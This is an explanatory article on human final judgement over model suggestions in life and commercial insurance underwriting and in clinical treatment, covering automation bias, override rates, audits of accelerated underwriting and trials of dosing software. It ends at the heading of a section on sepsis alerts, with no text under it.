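# Augmented intelligence in insurance underwriting and clinical treatment: human final judgement over model suggestions

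## What augmented intelligence and automation bias mean

Augmented intelligence is the use of a model to inform a person's decision, with the person keeping the final say. For example, when a woman applies for life insurance, the insurer's model uses her prescription history and medical claims to estimate how likely she is to die during the policy term, and gives her a high risk score. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms, reviews the score and the file and signs an offer at a higher premium. In a hospital, dosing software proposes an antibiotic dose based on the weight, age and kidney function of a man with a serious infection. A physician reads the proposal and signs the order.

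In both underwriting and treatment, a person is responsible for the outcome, and some laws and company policies require this. But a person's signature on a decision does not show how much of it was their own judgement. An underwriter may have weighed the model's score against everything else in the file, or may have just copied it. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied this problem as automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, against other evidence or without it. The case for leaving the final decision to a person depends on whether that person still corrects the model after getting used to following it.

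### From Engelbart to the American Medical Association

The idea is older than the current phrase. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. His example is an architect working at a large screen with a computer he calls a "clerk". The architect places the walls and windows, and the computer redraws the building, fetches catalogue data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he traced to W. Ross Ashby, but later adopted it. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of trained person, tools, language and methods, and thought it made little sense to improve one part without considering the rest.

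Engelbart's clerk calculates and displays, while the architect creates the design. A modern insurance risk model or dosing program suggests the decision itself, so the person may end up checking a choice instead of making one.

Technology companies later adopted the same terms. IBM told the commerce committee of the US Senate that it was guided by the use of artificial intelligence "to augment human intelligence". The American Medical Association (2018) quoted a similar statement that the company had made to the White House in 2016, and in June 2018 the association's House of Delegates adopted its first policy on the subject. The accompanying report called "augmented intelligence" the more appropriate term in health care, partly because experts had told Congress that general AI, which would match people across all mental tasks, was decades away. The available tools were therefore narrow and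 could only add to a clinician's abilities. The definition does not depend on this forecast, since the association's current page, *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, bases the term on AI's assistive role and on a design that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. The same page reports that more than 80% of physicians surveyed in 2026 used AI in their professional work, double the rate of 2023.

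The American Medical Association has not always limited "augmented intelligence" to systems that leave the final decision to a person. In a May 2019 letter, it said it used "artificial" and "augmented" intelligence interchangeably, and it counted autonomous AI, which decides without a person, as augmented intelligence (American Medical Association, 2019).

The term also comes with a promise of better results. *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, the American Medical Association's announcement of its 2018 policy, quotes board member Jesse Ehrenfeld as saying that AI combined with a human clinician can advance care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone". Researchers call this complementarity. It is a claim about results, so calling a system "augmented intelligence" does not make it true.

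### The forms that advice takes

How much a person still has to decide depends on what they see on the screen. The association's 2018 report describes the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which estimates a patient's risk of readmission from insurance claims before the patient arrives, then updates the estimate every 15 minutes from laboratory and clinical data. This score leaves much of the decision open, because the clinician still has to work out what to do about the risk. Partners Connected Health in Boston was testing a readmission score for heart patients that also listed the main factors behind it, which clinicians could check.

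A recommended action, such as a drug, a dose, or in underwriting "decline" or "offer at the standard rate", leaves the person less to decide. They can accept it as it stands, but to reject it they must come up with an alternative.

Alerts work differently because they direct attention. In breast screening, computer-aided detection software marks areas of an X-ray image that the clinician reading it might overlook. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe one such tool whose designers meant the marks only as prompts. The clinician was supposed to judge each marked area and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Clinicians who had already decided to recall her were not supposed to change that decision after seeing the prompts. An alerting system also influences people when it produces no alert, since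 they may take this as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A language model can combine these forms in one free-text answer, giving several possible diagnoses, a rough likelihood, a proposed treatment and the reasons for it. A clinician can use one part and drop the rest, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether the clinician followed the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts a laboratory analyser, which supplies data for the clinician to interpret, with systems that supply the interpretation. In a randomised trial included in the review, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76% on written, hypothetical cases, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. This is only one trial, but it gives clear reason not to treat a model's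 accuracy as the accuracy of the people who use it.

### Automation bias and its two errors

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation, where manufacturers and regulators had automated cockpits largely to reduce human error. It appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, and Alberdi and colleagues credit Mosier's group with introducing it in research on pilots in a simulated flight. Those pilots made two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a later report to NASA. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. Clinical writing uses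 almost the same definitions, as in van Zyl (2026), *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

The two opening cases can serve as examples. Suppose the applicant's score is high because she takes a drug common among heart patients, but a letter from her doctor in the file explains that she takes it for migraine. An underwriter who still charges the higher premium commits an error of commission. Now suppose the model flags nothing on another application, but a doctor's note in the file mentions a pending biopsy result. If the underwriter issues the policy at the standard rate without following up on the note, that is an error of omission.

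In the hospital, the dosing software may have used yesterday's kidney test, while this morning's result, on the same screen, shows that the patient's kidneys are failing and will clear the drug more slowly. A physician who signs the proposed dose makes an error of commission. An error of omission could occur if the hospital's record lacks a drug that another clinic prescribed. The patient mentioned the drug on admission, but no interaction alert appears, so the physician prescribes a second drug that interacts with it.

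Skitka's experiment shows how to separate these errors from ordinary inattention. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

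Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one of them followed none. Yet they did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, because the aid was usually right. So a tool can raise overall performance and still cause people to miss things they would have caught alone, and an average figure for "human plus model" does not show those misses.

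The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students put its reliability at about 82%. They followed its mistakes even though they underrated it, so blind faith does not explain the result very well either. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, and their error rates are weak evidence of how often a physician or an underwriter with years of practice would err, although Mosier's group had found both kinds of error in pilots.

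Alberdi and colleagues object to the usual explanation of automation bias as complacency, partly because it places the blame on the operator. In their own work on breast screening, they found signs of automation bias among readers who said they mistrusted the software. They suggest several ways errors of omission could arise. A reader may search the unmarked parts of an image less thoroughly, or treat the marks as evidence about cancer when the designers meant them only as prompts. A reader may also become less cautious without noticing, and recall a patient for a faint shadow only if the software marks it, when the shadow alone would once have been enough. False prompts also do harm, because explaining each one away takes time and attention from the rest of the search. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms are conjectures, but they matter for remedies because telling people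 to be vigilant addresses only some of them.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on a model too little. Algorithm aversion is distrust of a model after seeing it err, which can lead people to reject its advice even where it does better than they do. An underwriter who remembers one absurd score may discount later ones. Alert fatigue results from the volume of alerts. A physician who has dismissed dozens of trivial drug warnings in a shift may dismiss a serious one without reading it, even without any opinion about the software's accuracy.

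One person can show both automation bias and alert fatigue on the same day with the same system, by clicking past the alerts that appear and assuming that all is well when no alert appears. Whether physicians or underwriters trust models too much or too little therefore depends on the case, and in particular on whether the advice was right, so asking the question in general is not much use.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
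|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the person discards good advice |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the model's error becomes the person's | The person catches the error |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are explanations for them. A physician who follows a wrong dose because every available test supported it has had bad luck and isn't showing bias. The lower right-hand cell needs a qualification, because rejecting wrong advice guarantees the right choice only when there are two options. A physician who rejects a wrong dose can still choose another wrong dose. An override, a human decision that departs from the model's suggestion, therefore counts as a correction only once the outcome shows it was right.

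### Why agreement proves little

An insurer whose underwriters agree with the model 97% of the time cannot tell from that figure alone whether they are approving its suggestions without checking them. Underwriters who decide well will also agree often with a model that is usually right.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, each to be either accepted or declined, a model is right on 900. An underwriter who always follows it makes 100 wrong decisions. A second, more skilled underwriter rejects 80 of the model's 100 mistakes and, by misjudgement, 20 of its 900 correct suggestions. She agrees with the model 90% of the time and makes 40 wrong decisions. A third rejects 100 suggestions at random. He also agrees with the model 90% of the time, but he can expect to make about 180 wrong decisions, far more than if he had always followed it. An auditor who looked only at agreement rates could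 not distinguish the second underwriter from the third.

A person can also agree with a model without being influenced by it. The two often work from the same file, and if developers trained the model on the underwriters' own past decisions, we would expect them to agree. Even deliberate dependence is not always a mistake. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators under heavy workload knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks. Sánchez distinguishes clinicians who form a view before they consult the system, and check any disagreement, from clinicians who start from its output and defer to it. These are the ends of a scale Sánchez proposes, not observed types. Two clinicians at opposite ends could easily have the same agreement rate.

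A more useful figure is how often people agree with the model when it is wrong, compared with how often they make the same mistake unaided. Skitka could calculate something close to this for missed events because she had planted the failures and had a group without the aid. Insurers and hospitals rarely can, because a declined applicant never holds a policy to claim on and a patient receives only one of the possible doses.

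For this reason each kind of evidence can answer only part of the question. Insurers' records and audits show how often people depart from a model, but seldom whether they were right to. Studies in live care observe clinicians under their real workload, but usually without an agreed right answer for each patient. Theory can establish when a person could improve on a model. Controlled experiments supply known errors and count how many people follow them, but the cases are artificial. Field experiments can measure the financial value of overrides, typically at a single firm. Only studies lasting months or years can detect changes in reliance or skill, and tests of remedies are needed to show whether anything can be done about them. Laws and court rulings define what counts as a human decision, but a decision that meets the definition can still be bad.

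## How underwriters and models share the work

Some insurers decide some applications without an underwriter. The *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) covers 24 life insurers and their applications eligible for a faster route with fewer medical tests. In 2021, an average of 18% of these applications needed neither fluid tests (blood and urine samples) nor an underwriter. Another 37% needed an underwriter but no fluid tests, and 44% needed both. Some insurers required an underwriter for every decision, while one issued policies for 64% of its eligible applications without one. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, conducted the survey for the Society of Actuaries, and it covers practice between 2019 and 2022.

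In commercial insurance, which covers businesses, an underwriter usually still approves the price, but software prepares more and more of the file they read. In both kinds of insurance, people can correct a model only on the cases that reach them, and only with the information they see.

### A life-insurance application

In accelerated underwriting, insurers use data and models to decide which applicants can skip medical exams and fluid tests. US insurers launched the first programmes around 2012, and many extended theirs during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical exams were hard to arrange.

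Suppose a 38-year-old woman applies for $500,000 of term life insurance, which pays out only if she dies within a set number of years. The insurer first checks her age and the amount against the programme's limits. The most common limits in Klein and Li's survey were ages 18 to 60 and policies of $100,000 to $1 million, so she is eligible. She answers questions about her health, weight and smoking in an electronic application, and may answer more by phone. The insurer then orders her prescription history and driving record, and checks MIB, a database where life insurers share information from earlier applications. Eleven of the 24 insurers also used credit data to decide whether to waive tests.

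A rules engine, software that applies the insurer's fixed rules, then checks these data. For example, a rule may order laboratory tests straight away if she has disclosed diabetes, according to *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market*, a guide from Munich Re, which insures other insurers. If no rule stops the application, a predictive model gives her a risk score. The score helps to settle whether she can skip the tests and which risk class she belongs to, meaning a price band such as "preferred" for the healthiest non-smokers or "standard" for average ones. Half of the insurers that Klein and Li surveyed used a single algorithm for both purposes.

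An applicant with a good score and a clean file may get an immediate offer without an underwriter's review. Otherwise, her application goes to an underwriter. At 13 of the 24 insurers, the underwriter could order her medical records and still waive the medical exam and fluid tests if the records were reassuring. Klein and Li call this a hybrid programme. The underwriter can also require full underwriting, which includes the exam and tests.

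Some insurers automate only the easiest approvals. One told Klein and Li that its system could approve only applicants in its best risk class. On average, insurers also declined or postponed about 2% of eligible applications automatically, without fluid samples or an underwriter's review, and one insurer did so for 19%.

The choice of which cases to refer also determines which of the model's mistakes a person can catch. An underwriter may notice that a referred applicant is healthier than her score suggests. But if the model clears a man who has concealed a heart condition, and the insurer issues his policy automatically, no underwriter sees his file. The audits described below are meant to find mistakes of this kind.

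### A commercial policy

A business policy usually starts with a broker, who emails the insurer a submission. For a restaurant, this might contain an application form, an inspection report, a menu and a list of past claims. Someone has to get the facts out of these documents. hyperexponential (2026), a software company, describes a program called hyperoperator that extracts the data, applies the insurer's pricing and its rules on which risks it wants to insure, and prepares a file for a decision. In the company's demonstration, the program produced a price for a cyber-insurance submission in under three minutes with no manual data entry.

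An underwriter then accepts, changes or rejects the proposed price and terms, within an authority limit that sets how large or unusual a policy they can approve without asking someone more senior. For instance, a junior underwriter might be allowed to insure a building for up to $5 million and have to refer anything bigger.

Insurers can set limits of the same kind for software. One of hyperoperator's four modes completes the work without a person wherever the insurer's rules, confidence thresholds and authority limits allow. The company's chief executive, Amrit Santhirasenan, says the product helps underwriters "without taking judgment out of their hands". That depends on the settings each insurer chooses.

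For *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*, Davis (2026) interviewed Mike Maletsky, vice president of underwriting transformation at the specialty insurer Hiscox. Maletsky said Hiscox uses AI for administrative work and to find more information about each risk, while an underwriter still says yes or no. He compared underwriting five years ago to going round a house with a flashlight, and said AI had put a floodlight on the whole building. He argued that specialty insurance is hard to automate because no two accounts are alike.

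This is an executive's account of company policy, so it is better evidence of what Hiscox intends than of how its underwriters behave. Even a tool that only gathers facts can influence the decision, because an underwriter may not look for what the tool left out. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that X-ray readers may similarly overlook areas a tool has not marked.

Many insurers were not yet using AI to support their underwriters by early 2026. WTW's *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI report strong returns on investment* (2026) gives results from 59 property and casualty insurers in the United States and Canada. Close to 80% used advanced rating and pricing models, but only 16% used AI to augment human underwriting, while 60% planned to make this a priority by 2028. WTW advises insurers on such projects, and plans reported to a consultancy often slip.

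### An underwriting agent with a critic

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, built a system for commercial underwriting that cannot bind a policy, meaning commit the insurer to it. A language-model agent works through the submission and the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation to bind, decline or refer. A critic agent, instructed to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, checks the draft's facts against the documents and looks for broken rules, and the underwriting agent then revises the draft once. The underwriter sees the recommendation with its sources, can ask about it in a chat window, and accepts, changes or overrides it. The agents can retrieve data but not alter it, and their output format has no field for binding a policy.

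In one test case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. Without the critic, the agent missed the contradiction and recommended cover at the standard restaurant rate. The critic flagged it, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on clarifying the liquor risk.

In late 2025, Roy and Singh ran both agents on 500 curated cases using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the critic raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and reduced the share of outputs containing invented details from 11.3% to 3.8%. The agent would have wrongly accepted 18 risks without the critic and five with it. The critic helped most on complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%.

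"Accuracy" here means agreement with experienced underwriters, who agreed on an answer for each case, with a senior reviewer deciding disputes. The human baseline therefore scored 100% by definition. The experiment is a fair test of whether the critic helps the agent, but it cannot test whether a person improves on the agent, because the scoring counts every departure from the experts as an error. Roy and Singh also had no data on later claims, and describe their results as an upper bound on what an insurer would see in practice.

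A case took about two hours by hand, but with the agents' help the underwriter spent five to ten minutes on review and adjustment. An underwriter is unlikely to reread the whole file in that time, so most of what they know about the case must come from the recommendation. In another test case, neither agent fully recognised that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule. An underwriter who relied on the agents' summary could easily miss it too, which would be an error of omission. Roy and Singh acknowledge the danger of automation bias and recommend regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept the recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

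### Why insurers wanted models

Insurers use models partly to save time. In Capgemini's *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2024*, underwriters said they spent 41% to 43% of their time on administrative work. mea Platform's *Insurers Are Ready to Hand Repeatable Work to AI* reports a survey, paid for by the software vendor, in which insurers estimated that they decline or fail to quote one in nine submissions because their operations cannot keep up, even though they want the risk.

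Underwriters disagree with each other far more than their managers suppose. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test of this in their 2021 book *Noise*. Underwriters at a large insurance company independently priced the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The typical difference was 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. At 55%, one underwriter might quote $7,250 for a policy and another $12,750.

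Such a test is called a noise audit. It doesn't require knowing the right price, because if two people give very different prices for the same risk, at least one of them must be wrong. The mistakes don't cancel out over many policies, because the insurer loses customers when it overprices and loses money when it underprices.

A model that always gives the same price for the same file removes this kind of variation, but when it is wrong, it is wrong for every similar customer. Speakers at an industry conference in London similarly said that insurers' past decisions already contain human inconsistency, which AI could amplify or reduce depending on data and oversight (S&P Global, 2026).

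Noise complicates the case for human final judgement. Overriding a model improves prices when the underwriter is responding to something real in the file, such as the doctor's letter about migraine. But if overrides mostly depend on who happened to pick up the file, the insurer has paid for a consistent model and still gets inconsistent prices. The noise audit can't distinguish between these cases, because it measured underwriters' disagreement with each other and not with a model. But its results mean that the unaided underwriter is a weak standard for judging either the model or the person using it.

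### Two ways to audit accelerated underwriting

Life insurers find it particularly hard to tell whether an accelerated programme works, because most of the people they insure are young and healthy, and few will die for many years. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, explain that insurers therefore check a sample of decisions against fuller evidence.

In a random holdout, the insurer picks some applicants who qualified to skip the tests and sends them through full underwriting before making a final offer. In a post-issue audit, it issues the policy first, then obtains the customer's medical records, usually a statement from their doctor or an electronic health record. An underwriter works out which risk class the fuller evidence supports, and the insurer compares this with the class the programme assigned. If an audit reveals that a customer concealed something important,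 the insurer may rescind the policy, cancelling it as though it had never existed.

The insurer then converts the differences into mortality slippage. This is the extra mortality it should expect because the accelerated programme put some people in a better risk class than full underwriting would have. In its simplest form:

slippage = (average mortality implied by the audited classes ÷ average mortality implied by the accelerated classes) − 1

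Suppose an insurer prices 100 people at a standard risk of 1, and an audit finds that five of them carry double that risk. Their average risk is then (95 × 1 + 5 × 2) ÷ 100 = 1.05. Slippage is 5%, so the insurer should expect 5% more deaths than it priced for.

People whom the insurer should have declined add much more to slippage, and their mortality is partly guesswork because insurers don't normally cover them. Munich Re assumes five times the standard mortality, so one such person among the 100 adds four percentage points, nearly as much as all five people in the example. At three times the standard mortality, the same person adds only two points. Mistakes in the other direction reduce slippage. If the programme was too strict with ten people whose true risk is 80% of standard, slippage falls by two points. In practice, insurers can also weight each policy by its expected claims.

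Insurers estimate slippage from risk classes, so they can calculate it years before death claims come in, but the estimate is only as accurate as their assumptions.

### What the audits found

Munich Re, where Seeman and Herzog work, collected 11 years of audit results from insurers, covering more than 33,000 people in 30 US accelerated underwriting programmes. Overall, the programmes had assigned the correct risk class in 81% of audited cases. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* breaks this figure down by type of audit.

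| | Random holdout | Post-issue audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Before the final offer | After the insurer issues the policy |
| **Evidence** | Medical exam and fluid tests | Mostly doctors' statements |
| **Cases in the same risk class** | 77% | 86% |
| **Estimated mortality slippage** | 12% | 15% |
| **Better at finding** | Smoking and small differences in class | Undisclosed illness and substance use |

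Post-issue audits agreed with the programme more often than holdouts did, but produced higher slippage. This is because holdouts find many small differences, such as a customer whose cholesterol puts her in the second-best class instead of the best, and about nine times as many cases in which the programme was too strict. The medical records used in audits reveal fewer differences, but more of them are serious, such as a history of illness that would have led to a refusal.

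Each method also misses things. An applicant who has lied about an illness may withdraw when the insurer asks for a blood sample. The withdrawal protects the insurer from that applicant, but makes the remaining sample look healthier than the people who get policies without a check. In an earlier Munich Re survey, an average of 10% of people selected for a holdout withdrew. Post-issue audits avoid withdrawals because the customer doesn't have to do anything, but doctors often don't record smoking or don't know about it. The audits are also designed to look for reasons to worsen a customer's risk class, which could push the estimate up.

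Klein and Li collected insurers' own slippage estimates, which varied far more. For 2022, random holdouts at 15 insurers gave an average of 17%, with a range from −4% to 70%, while post-issue audits at six insurers gave an average of 9%. Post-issue audits had given the higher figure in Munich Re's data. Because so few insurers answered, I would put more weight on Munich Re's case-level data, though its figures also combine programmes with different rules and customers.

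Klein and Li found that 15 of 24 insurers conducted post-issue audits. They also found that insurers expected to hold out an average of only 4% of eligible applications in 2022, and that six of the 21 that gave a figure expected to hold out none.

### Age, policy size and human review

Seeman and Herzog could also compare slippage across kinds of policy for 25 programmes, with more than 28,000 audited cases. Slippage rose with the customer's age. Older people have more conditions for an exam or a blood test to find, so an insurer gives up more by waiving those checks.

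Slippage fell as policies got larger. Seeman and Herzog mention human review as a possible reason, since insurers tend to have an underwriter look at more of their large policies. They also mention stricter data requirements for large policies and differences between the people who buy large and small ones, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that human review catches the model's mistakes.

Klein and Li's survey shows how hard it would be to separate the effect of human review on large policies from the effects of extra medical evidence, checks and age. One insurer required a doctor's statement from applicants aged 50 or over who wanted more than $1 million of cover. Another held out every tenth case below $1 million for checking, but every fifth case above it, and applicants or agents who expect a check may answer more truthfully. Several insurers offered their largest accelerated policies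 only to people aged 50 or under, who would have lower slippage whatever the underwriter did. To measure the effect of human review, an insurer would have to take similar large applications, with the same data, and randomly choose which ones an underwriter sees.

More fundamentally, these audits reveal little about human judgement because they compare a decision made on limited evidence with one made on fuller evidence. Of the confirmed tobacco users in Munich Re's data, 40% had not admitted to smoking. An underwriter with the same application and prescription history would probably have missed most of that 40% too. Much of the slippage therefore comes from missing information, such as blood test results, which adding an underwriter would not supply.

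Better data might help insurers choose which applications to accelerate. Munich Re asked underwriters to assess more than 800 files with and without electronic health records. The records raised the share of cases that could get an accelerated decision from 68% to 79%. They also identified applicants who would otherwise have wrongly received an accelerated offer. The insurer should have declined 4% and referred 8% to an underwriter. Munich Re has an interest in this result because it offers insurers help with such tools, but as a reinsurer it also shares the losses when an accelerated programme goes wrong.

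Seeman and Herzog also found that slippage had risen over the 11 years, and that among programmes with several consecutive years of data, more were getting worse than better. They suggest that applicants have become more aware of the route without fluid tests, which could attract people with something to hide. If so, a programme that an insurer tested carefully at launch can deteriorate without any change to the model.

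### What underwriters say about the models

Software vendors and consultancies paid for most surveys of underwriters' own views. Capgemini's *Insurance leaders optimistic about AI’s impact on underwriting quality and fraud reduction* (2024) draws on a survey of 201 underwriters and 294 insurance executives, conducted for the consultancy's annual report. Among the underwriters, 43% said they trusted and regularly accepted automated recommendations from predictive tools. Among the executives, 62% thought AI was improving underwriting quality and reducing fraud. Capgemini attributed the underwriters' hesitation to tools that seemed too complex, which 67% mentioned, and doubts about the data, which 59% mentioned.

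The 43% figure is more than two years old and, like any agreement rate, it does not show whether the underwriters were right to accept the recommendations.

The newest survey is hyperexponential's *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026), published in September. The company, which sells underwriting software, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to survey 350 senior people in commercial underwriting in the United Kingdom and the United States. Rosanes (2026) points out in *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* that readers should keep that commercial interest in mind.

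Of the respondents, 51% said AI's biggest contribution so far was saving time on administration, and only 21% said it had improved the quality of their decisions. This result is unflattering for a software vendor and therefore somewhat more credible, though the company also concludes from it that insurers need software offering more context. For every task in the survey, the most popular arrangement was "AI suggests, I approve". Support for letting AI act alone ranged from 34% for taking in data to 8% for coaching junior underwriters.

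These answers show that underwriters want to keep the final say, but not how carefully they use it. Of the respondents, 38% also said that pressure to bind policies quickly, at the expense of analysis, hampered their decisions. That pressure gives underwriters an obvious reason to approve a finished recommendation without much checking. Senior managers may also have a more favorable view than underwriters of how well the tools fit into daily work. Among chief underwriting officers, 29% said AI felt fully integrated into their workflow, compared with 12% of senior and lead underwriters.

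The most useful evidence would be a record of how often underwriters override a model and how often they are right to. Roy and Singh list the override rate among their measures but report no figure for it. Munich Re's audits don't supply one either, since they compare an accelerated programme's decisions, whether made by software or an underwriter, with fuller evidence. Many insurers may not know their own rate. According to Capgemini's *The Moment of AI Truth for Property & Casualty Insurance*, which covers the consultancy's 2026 report, 42% of insurers track no AI metrics.

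An insurer that records every override still has to wait for claims to learn which ones were right, and in life insurance that can take decades. Lenders usually find out much sooner whether a borrower repays, so researchers have been able to measure the value of overrides in field experiments.

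## How clinicians and models share treatment decisions

Software that advises on treatment usually logs each suggestion and what the clinician did next, so hospitals often have a record of overrides that many insurers lack. Researchers can use it to count the overrides, but finding out which ones were right is much harder.

Most physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI, but the survey counted any professional use, so the share who act on a model's treatment advice is probably smaller. That share could grow quickly, since OpenAI now offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified US medical professionals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). The longest record of how clinicians respond to a computer's advice comes from much simpler software that warns them about drugs.

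### Drug alerts

When a physician orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If it finds a conflict, it shows a warning before the order goes through. The physician can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list.

Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later classed as clinically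 insignificant. A physician who dismissed every alert there would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed about four per admission that deserved attention. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

Researchers can sometimes check an override against the patient's history. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a search for patients who had already received the drug that set off an allergy alert. If a patient had taken it without a reaction, the alert was probably false and the physician was right to override it. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a warning meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital. It also appeared when an outpatient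 clinician opened the record, and that clinician could do nothing useful except dismiss it.

Some overrides only postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again (22.7% of all alerts). Others said they would review the chart or talk to the patient first. In written comments, some explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, while others left the matter to another physician. Both responses count as overrides, although intolerance is a good reason to depart from the software and leaving the matter to someone else might mean that nobody acts.

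A patient's history can influence clinicians' decisions more than the warning does. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts. But they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and only 4% when the patient had not, a figure calculated from the published counts. Clinicians may reasonably discount a warning about a drug that the patient has already taken safely. They may also renew a familiar prescription without much thought, and the log records both kinds of override the same way.

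How often clinicians comply with an alert also depends on how the hospital sets it up. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of mistake, so part of the gap may reflect how serious the mistakes were. Even so, a high compliance rate may mainly reflect how hard the hospital has made its alerts to ignore.

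### Insulin doses

Drug alerts warn physicians about a choice they have already made. Insulin software suggests a dose, and researchers have compared it with specialists in randomised trials.

*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri et al. for the NextDREAM Consortium, 2020) reports a trial of 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. Every three weeks, a program called DreaMed Advisor worked out new pump settings for half of them, and physicians from specialist diabetes centres did so for the other half. After six months, the two groups had statistically similar glucose control. A later review, *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, reports that the software group had fewer severe adverse events.

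The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning the researchers chose in advance how much worse the software's results could be and still count as acceptable. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a similar result from a comparison with senior endocrinology physicians in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes.

These results are stronger than any count of accepted advice because the researchers measured what happened to patients. They give a clinic good reason to use the software's doses, but they don't show how much a physician adds by reviewing each dose, because the researchers compared one source of doses with another. Diabetes specialists also often recommend different changes from the same data, so when one specialist overrides the software, another might well have agreed with the software.

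Patients can override dosing software too. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues in which adults with type 1 diabetes used two insulin calculators, one that adapted its advice to them and an ordinary one, in varying order. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's mealtime doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and they made larger cuts to the adaptive calculator's doses. Their glucose control did not differ significantly between the two. The reviewers suspect that low trust limited the adaptive calculator's benefit, but the patients may have been right to take less insulin than it proposed. The trial analysed only 33 people, too few to show which explanation is correct.

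### Radiotherapy plans and Watson for Oncology

A radiotherapy plan specifies how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing the organs around it. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* summarises a 2021 study in which McIntosh and colleagues trained a model to produce such plans for men with prostate cancer. A clinician who did not know which plans came from the model judged 89% of the model's plans acceptable, and preferred them to human-made plans in 72% of direct comparisons. The model also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47.

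The hospital then let treating physicians choose between the plans for patients about to receive radiation. The rate at which they chose the model's plans fell by 21%, even where reviewers had agreed the model's plan was better on the measurements.

The physicians may have known something about their own patients that the measurements left out, and they may also have become more cautious because a real person would live with the result. To find out whether this caution helped, researchers would have to compare tumour control and side effects over several years, and the summary includes no such comparison. The drop does show that physicians' preferences in simulation can overstate how often they will use a model in care.

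Watson for Oncology shows a different problem with measuring success by physicians' choices. IBM sold the system to hospitals in the 2010s to rank treatment options for cancer patients. Hospitals tested it by comparing its recommendations with those of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment, and reported high agreement as a success. But agreement did not show that the advice was right, and it meant that the system had not changed the patient's treatment.

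### Sepsis alerts and fluid advice

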